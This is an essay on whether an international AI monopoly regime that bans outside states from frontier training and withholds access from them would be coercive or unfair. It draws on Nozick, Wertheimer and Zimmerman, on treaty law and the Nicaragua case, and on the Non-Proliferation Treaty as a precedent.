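The United States has since tightened its controls on Chinese access to computing power. Chinese laboratories could not import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. Since 19 November, operators of data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence for the advanced chips they use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

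Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, twice the present gap, if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Over three years, it would release about three major models instead of six.

This is the most direct evidence that access can help a foreign programme and that withdrawing it can hold one back. But it is only a forecast by a company with an interest in how governments see the rule, and it concerns a delay. A delay might still be useful to a regime, because a rival that falls behind by a year or two gives the monopoly developer more time for safety. The drawback would come later, if Chinese companies used the time to develop better chips of their own.

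Shutting a country out of AI models has been less effective than restricting its computing. A laboratory can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting millions of answers through thousands of fake accounts. Neither company offered its chatbot in China, so ordinary users there went without it, but if the accusations are right, the laboratories still got what was most useful for a rival programme. A monopoly developer that excluded a state would face the same problem, because the state's engineers could open accounts in member countries.

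A state that loses access to American models can also use Chinese ones. Froman describes a choice between models that a country could lose at any time and domestic or open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind and carry their own risks. He thinks some governments may choose independence even if the models are worse.

The Chinese models are already popular with customers who are free to choose. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), in The Record, describes a November report in which two Republican committee chairs in Congress name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American users of Chinese models with downloadable weights, and warn that removing the models later would take years. These companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. Since the June order never targeted American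 companies, the spread of Chinese models is not good evidence that exclusion drives customers away.

A rival supplier changes what exclusion can achieve. A hesitant state that can download a good Chinese model still has AI and has less need to build its own, so it may simply change supplier. Its engineers can also study and retrain the model, which teaches them more than an API would. China may gain even more than the state does, because each new user makes it harder for the regime to persuade China that it has little to lose by joining.

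The November rule affects these states too. If Moonshot releases new models half as often, a government in Africa or South-East Asia that relies on them will fall further behind, even though it has not trained any models or broken any rules.

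## Is withholding benefits coercive or unfair?

Coercion usually involves a demand. A poor state that falls behind because an American rule limits the chips Chinese laboratories can rent is worse off, but the United States has demanded nothing of it. A regime that withheld AI from outside states would be making a demand, because it would want each of them to join, or at least to do no frontier training. Whether that pressure is coercive is a separate question from whether it is unfair, since a seller can charge an unfair price without threatening anyone.

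### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophers who study coercion start from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises, one party coerces another when it wants to stop the other from doing something, credibly says it will respond in a way that makes the action less attractive, and the other refrains partly to avoid that response.

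An ordinary offer has much the same form as a threat, since a shopkeeper who keeps the goods until the customer pays also attaches a consequence to a choice. Nozick distinguished the two by comparing what happens on refusal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A person who refuses a robber ends up worse off than she would normally be, whereas a customer who declines a travel agent's holiday is no worse off than before.

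Telling a state that it must join to get access to the monopoly's models sounds like an offer, while telling it to stop training or lose the AI trade it already has sounds like a threat. Forethought's draft combines the two, giving access and profits to states in good standing and imposing a trade ban on the rest. Philosophers call this mixture a "throffer", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a threat because refusing leaves the state below the baseline.

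"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. He also imagined a dealer who has always sold an addict a drug for $20 and now demands a disagreeable favour as well. Nozick considered both proposals threats, even if the dealer ought not to be selling the drug at all. In each case he used the baseline the recipient would prefer.

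Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) defines a threat by a moral baseline. On his account, a regime threatens a state only if refusing would leave the state worse off than it ought to be, usually because the regime would violate its rights. The threat is coercive only if the state also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A state that could switch to a good Chinese model would have a choice, so the same terms become more coercive as the monopoly becomes more complete.

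### How a ban on building changes the comparison

The regime would use export controls and trade penalties to stop other states from building frontier AI, so refusing to share the benefits may be more than withholding a favour. If the members had built the only frontier AI but left everyone else free to try, an outside state that received nothing could hardly complain of a threat.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, explains the difference without appealing to rights. He imagines that a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there, which is still better than starving. The owner of the island's other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland. By this test,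 a regime coerces a state if the regime's own ban keeps the state from something better.

Zimmerman's penicillin example is even closer to an AI monopoly. If a trader quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges an infected customer an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to say that the trader coerces the customer. If an accident had destroyed everybody else's penicillin, a seller charging the same price would only be exploiting the customer. A treaty monopoly resembles the cornered market because its ban removes other sellers, which affects even states that could never have built frontier AI.

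The danger of frontier AI complicates this. Zimmerman also considers a man who steals a car and uses it for years until the owner takes it back. The owner then offers to let him have the car again if he does an unpleasant task, and Zimmerman is unsure whether this is coercion. If no state has a right to risk other people's lives by developing frontier AI, a state that loses its frontier programme may be in a similar position to the man who stole the car.

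On Wertheimer's account, if the ban is justified, the regime is making no threat, because the state would be no worse off than it ought to be. On Zimmerman's account, the regime might still be coercing the state. Its defenders would then have to argue that the coercion was justified, as most people think it is when a court enforces the law. On both accounts, the answer depends on how dangerous competing projects would be.

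### Three outside states

An example shows how much the danger matters. Suppose AI would change the yearly income of three outside states by these percentages:

| | Competing developers, no ban | Ban, and the regime refuses access |
|---|---|---|
| Could never have built frontier AI | +6 | 0 |
| Could have built it | +10 | 0 |
| Already depends on the regime's models | +6 | −5 |

Competition is also more dangerous than a monopoly. Let *p* be the extra yearly chance of a disaster that costs every state a full year's income. A world without the ban is then worth 6 − 100*p* to the state that could never have built frontier AI. Refusal leaves that state worse off than it would be without the regime only if *p* is below 6 per cent. The threshold is 10 per cent for the state that could have built frontier AI and 11 per cent for the dependent state.

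If *p* is 3 per cent, the regime would have to give the three states benefits worth 3, 7 and 8 per cent of their income to make up for their losses from the ban and the refusal. Anyone who expects the disaster to cost a hundred years' income would divide all three thresholds by a hundred and conclude that the ban wrongs almost nobody. People who fear extinction therefore see little to compensate, but those who think the danger is exaggerated believe that powerful states are closing a market.

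Under a monopoly, a state that could never have built frontier AI loses its other suppliers. How much this harms the state depends on what those suppliers would have offered. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, and that the market might spread AI quickly without any sharing scheme. But they also calculated, around the start of 2025, that moderate use of Anthropic's API cost about $18 a month, 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. People who could not have paid the other suppliers' prices lose less when those suppliers disappear.

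The regime can still treat such a state unfairly without coercing it. In another of Zimmerman's examples, a passer-by offers to rescue a drowning man in exchange for his life savings. Zimmerman considers this exploitation rather than coercion because the passer-by did not push the man in, though he thinks the promise is probably void. A regime would be open to the same criticism if it charged a poor country all it could pay for a medicine, or if it refused a medicine it could supply almost for free, regardless of what it owed under the human right to share in the benefits of science.

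The ban most directly affects states that could have built frontier AI, because they have to give up their own programmes. On Nozick's definition, coercion has to succeed. This has the odd result that a country such as France or Canada would be coerced if it gave up its plans for fear of losing trade, but a rival that ignored the ban and kept training would not be.

The dependent state is in the position of Nozick's addict. Even if the regime never had a duty to supply it, regular supply has become the normal course of events, so a new condition on that supply is a threat. The philosopher Joan McGregor would reach the same conclusion without appealing to a baseline. In her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one that depends on it by taking advantage of its influence over whether the weaker party suffers some serious harm.

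The supplier's intention may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with a serious crime and then offer him a lesser charge. One believes the serious charge is sound and thinks of the bargain later. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the suspect. Zimmerman thinks only the second offer is coercive. Similarly, a regime that withdrew a model because of a security flaw would harm dependent states but not coerce them, unless it then used the withdrawal to extract something else.

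### Who may forbid others to take a risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered when people may forbid someone else's risky activity. His main example is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people forbid it for their own safety, so he has to pay for taxis while they go on driving. Nozick concluded that they must compensate him for the disadvantage. He did not think people owe anything to someone they stop from subjecting them to Russian roulette, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an especially dangerous process but has other profitable ones.

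Frontier training looks more like the dangerous process, since hardly any states do it and a state that gives it up can still use smaller models. It would look more like driving if most members ran their economies on AGI. A state without access would then lack something ordinary elsewhere because other states had forbidden it to make its own.

Nozick's principle would also limit the payment. Suppose a state's programme would have earned $50 billion a year, the AI it may still build earns $20 billion, and comparable countries earn $30 billion. The state has lost $30 billion, but the principle would compensate only its disadvantage compared with the normal situation, which is $10 billion. If its restraint were worth $100 billion to the members, it might have bargained for anything from $30 billion to $100 billion. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, points out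 that Nozick admits to having no theory of disadvantage, so a rival would dispute the $10 billion.

The principle does answer the worry that paying states to stop would lead others to start programmes just to be paid. Nozick argued that someone who plans a nuisance only to sell a promise not to go ahead offers nothing of value. On Handfield's reading, those who forbid the nuisance owe that person nothing. The regime would still have to work out which states had started programmes only for the payment.

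Another part of the book is less favourable to a monopoly. Nozick imagined many people whose activities are each tolerable but together endanger everyone. Others may join together to stop the activities as a whole, but he could see no procedure that would entitle them to choose who may carry on, and he thought no association had this right, "however dominant". The people concerned might share out permits themselves, perhaps by lot, though each would be tempted to stay out. Nozick's objection to choosing who may carry on applies to a monopoly, whose members forbid everyone else's training and continue their own, but not to a worldwide halt.

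Defenders of members-only terms might appeal to fairness instead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrain themselves in a joint scheme, those who benefit from it owe similar restraint. Outside states benefit from the members' restraint, so by this principle they should accept the training limit. Nozick rejected this principle, arguing that if neighbours take turns running an entertaining public-address system, someone who has enjoyed listening need not give up a day when his turn comes.

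The comparison is weaker because protection from a catastrophe is worth far more than entertainment. But Hart's principle covers only just schemes that benefit everyone involved, so a regime that relied on it would first have to show that its terms were fair. The principle also does not justify withholding medicine from a state that already observes the limit.

Nozick used the compensation principle in an argument for a minimal state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) calls that argument the most impressive modern attempt of its kind but considers it a failure. The principle is still useful here because Nozick was very reluctant to recognise duties to share. If even he thought that some bans require payment, a regime will find it harder to dismiss compensation as charity.

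### How sharing can become pressure

Dennis and colleagues warn that states with frontier AI could use benefit-sharing to push poorer countries into bad deals. For example, a state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions. The agreement would mainly preserve that state's lead, and the poorer country would get part of what it would have had without the restrictions.

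Many countries can already buy frontier chips and trade in AI products. Forethought promises both, but compared with the present, these promises are exemptions from restrictions the regime itself would impose. The regime's supporters could reply that the present is a bad baseline, because a world in which anyone can buy the chips may soon be too dangerous.

A generous deal can also become coercive once a country's hospitals and public services rely on the shared models. The regime might at first ask only that the country limit its AI training, then years later threaten to end access unless the country changes its tax law or supports the regime in an unrelated dispute. This could happen even if nobody planned it from the start. A rule allowing the regime to suspend access only for breaches of the training limit or misuse of the models would remove much of the opportunity for such threats.

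Conditions on use are the hardest to judge, because they may be genuine safety measures. Dennis and colleagues give the example of shared computing equipment that reports on how its owner uses it. This would help the regime detect forbidden training, but it would also let outsiders watch a government's work and would limit the self-determination that sharing was meant to support. Monitoring the size of training runs is easier to defend than reading what hospitals and ministries ask the model.

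Some philosophers think that international institutions can coerce people without making a specific threat to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* describes several versions of this view. Nicole Hassoun argues that an international institution that coerces people must ensure they have the basic capabilities they need to consent to it. Her argument would support a humanitarian minimum in every state the regime's rules affect.

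Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries wrong the poor by excluding them from the world's natural resources without compensation. His argument does not transfer easily to AI models, because people have to build them. It applies better to land or minerals that AI might make valuable, and Forethought's promise of a fair share of "newly-valuable resources" could partly answer it. Kok-Chor Tan replies that these arguments are redundant, because people already have a duty to relieve severe deprivation, whether or not anyone has coerced the poor.

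### What international law forbids

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Under Article 35, the state takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts it in writing. The regime's computing limit would therefore not bind outside states, however many countries had signed.

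The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), stating that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except rules that the state itself has accepted. By analogy, an outside state would be free to train frontier AI unless some other rule of international law forbade it.

Benefits are simpler because, under Article 36, members can give a right to outside states, which are presumed to agree unless they indicate otherwise. Those states must still meet any conditions the treaty sets. Forethought's profit share could work this way. Under Article 37, members could later revoke the right, unless they had intended it to be irrevocable without the outside state's consent. A sentence in the treaty stating that intention would make the benefits of good standing much more secure.

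Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the United Nations Charter. During the negotiations, 19 countries, mostly in Africa and Asia, wanted force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration that condemned such pressure but did not make it a ground for voiding treaties. A government that joined an AI regime only to escape a trade ban therefore could not use Article 52 to get out.

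The same article could cause problems for the regime's founders. Forethought lists ways other countries might push the United States towards an international project, including withholding chips and chip-making machines, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war. If the United States signed because of an unlawful threat of force, it could later argue that the treaty was void.

The United Nations General Assembly went further in its 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, adopted without a vote. It declared that no state may use economic, political or any other measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. Read literally, this would cover a trade ban meant to stop a country from training AI on its own territory. But the Assembly's declarations do not bind states by themselves, and the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to treat economic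 pressure as unlawful intervention.

Nicaragua argued at the International Court of Justice that economic measures the United States had taken against it amounted, taken together, to unlawful intervention, though its lawyers admitted that some were lawful individually. The United States had ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The court rejected the argument, but found by 12 votes to three that the United States had broken the rule against intervention by arming and financing the contra rebels. The United States had withdrawn from the case and did not comply with the judgment.

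The embargo was still unlawful, because it broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The judges reasoned that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless a treaty or other specific duty prevents it. A state that plans to depend on the regime's models should therefore insist on a treaty that guarantees supply and requires notice before it ends. Most countries also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid members to discriminate among one another. A ban on AI-related trade with some members would probably have to qualify under the rules' national security exception.

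### Fair terms that fix a lasting divide

Terms can be lawful, voluntary and generous and still leave outside states permanently behind. Suppose a member and an outside state in good standing start with equal incomes, and both would grow by 3 per cent a year without the regime. With it, the member grows by 10 per cent and the outside state by 5 per cent. The outside state is better off every year than it would have been, so the regime passes the baseline test. But after 20 years its income is only 39 per cent of the member's.

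The gap matters because a state that far behind can no longer bargain. If the members worsen the terms, it has no programme of its own to fall back on and little that they need. Forethought calls the founding group in its own plan "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The injustice would be easier to accept if it were temporary.

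The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of a temporary inequality that became permanent. It allows five members to have nuclear weapons and prohibits the rest from having them. Dennis and colleagues note that the restrictions improved global security but created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious over time. India has been among the harshest critics. In 1998, shortly before he became its foreign minister, Jaswant Singh published an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

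Under Article VI, members promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. After 25 years, they also had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers renewed their promise to work towards disarmament and agreed to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. That treaty was completed on time but has still not taken effect. By agreeing to the indefinite extension, states without nuclear weapons had given up their main chance to make the original treaty's survival depend on disarmament.

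Many of them have since backed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that the states without weapons gained as well. A country with five neighbours gives up one possible weapons programme and gets inspections in all five. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of the difference, but the treaty probably made it easier for governments to go without nuclear weapons, because they could see that their neighbours were doing the same.

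This reply would also apply to an AI regime if the regime's safety benefits were real. Some of the grievance would carry over too, and might be worse. Nuclear weapons do not make a country richer, and countries such as Germany and Japan prospered without them. A monopoly on AGI could improve nearly everything its members produce, so the gap between them and other states might widen every year, as in the example.

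### Terms that would be easier to defend

If membership is open, the regime can more plausibly say that the consequences of staying out result from a state's own choice. Forethought's provision for excluding willing applicants weakens that argument, though its defenders could reply that some applicants would join only to steal the model weights. People who want to admit only democracies would also oppose fully open membership. Critics who oppose any monopoly object instead that joining does not give a country back the ability to build its own AI.

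Membership is not really open to a country that cannot afford the duties. A country that cannot invest $1 billion needs a way to join without investing. A country with no large data centres does not need the same inspections as China, but it would have to let inspectors into any large cluster it later built. The founders may object to free membership because investors pay for the training runs. MIRI, which wants strict verification, would accept helping countries with the costs but probably not weakening the inspections.

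The argument about baselines implies that a state should be compensated for the ban, at least if the ban leaves it worse off even after counting the danger removed. O'Keefe already describes benefit-sharing as compensation for the burdens of regulation and non-proliferation, though mainly for members. An outside state that accepts the limit bears one of the same burdens, so it has a similar claim. Supporters of members-only terms would object that paying such states rewards them for not joining. People who compare frontier training to releasing smallpox would deny that the ban takes away anything worth compensating. A rival state would consider compensation for disadvantage alone far too little.

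An independent panel would have to decide whether a state had broken the limit, because the regime's members profit when another state loses its standing. The United States would oppose this most strongly, because it would lose its power over the decision. A hearing could also take months, while a dangerous training run might finish sooner. The regime could suspend access to models for a short fixed period while the panel considered the case, without suspending access to medicines.

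Review dates address the concern that the divide between members and non-members will last. Forethought's proposed treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace by 2045 or within five years of the development of AGI, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with interim agreements, signed in 1964, which gave the American participant about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. By then the Europeans and Japanese had become important customers and could insist on changes.

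Outside states would want the first review to happen before AGI arrives, because afterward the founders might not need anyone else's cooperation. Supporters of a strict limit would object that the danger would not end on a fixed date, and that a rival could spend the years before that date preparing to race. Each side would also try to control what happens if the review ends without a deal. If the old terms continue, the founders gain by stalling. If the whole treaty lapses, any group large enough to block a deal can threaten to restart the race. The treaty could instead keep the training limit in force and let only the founders' extra votes expire.
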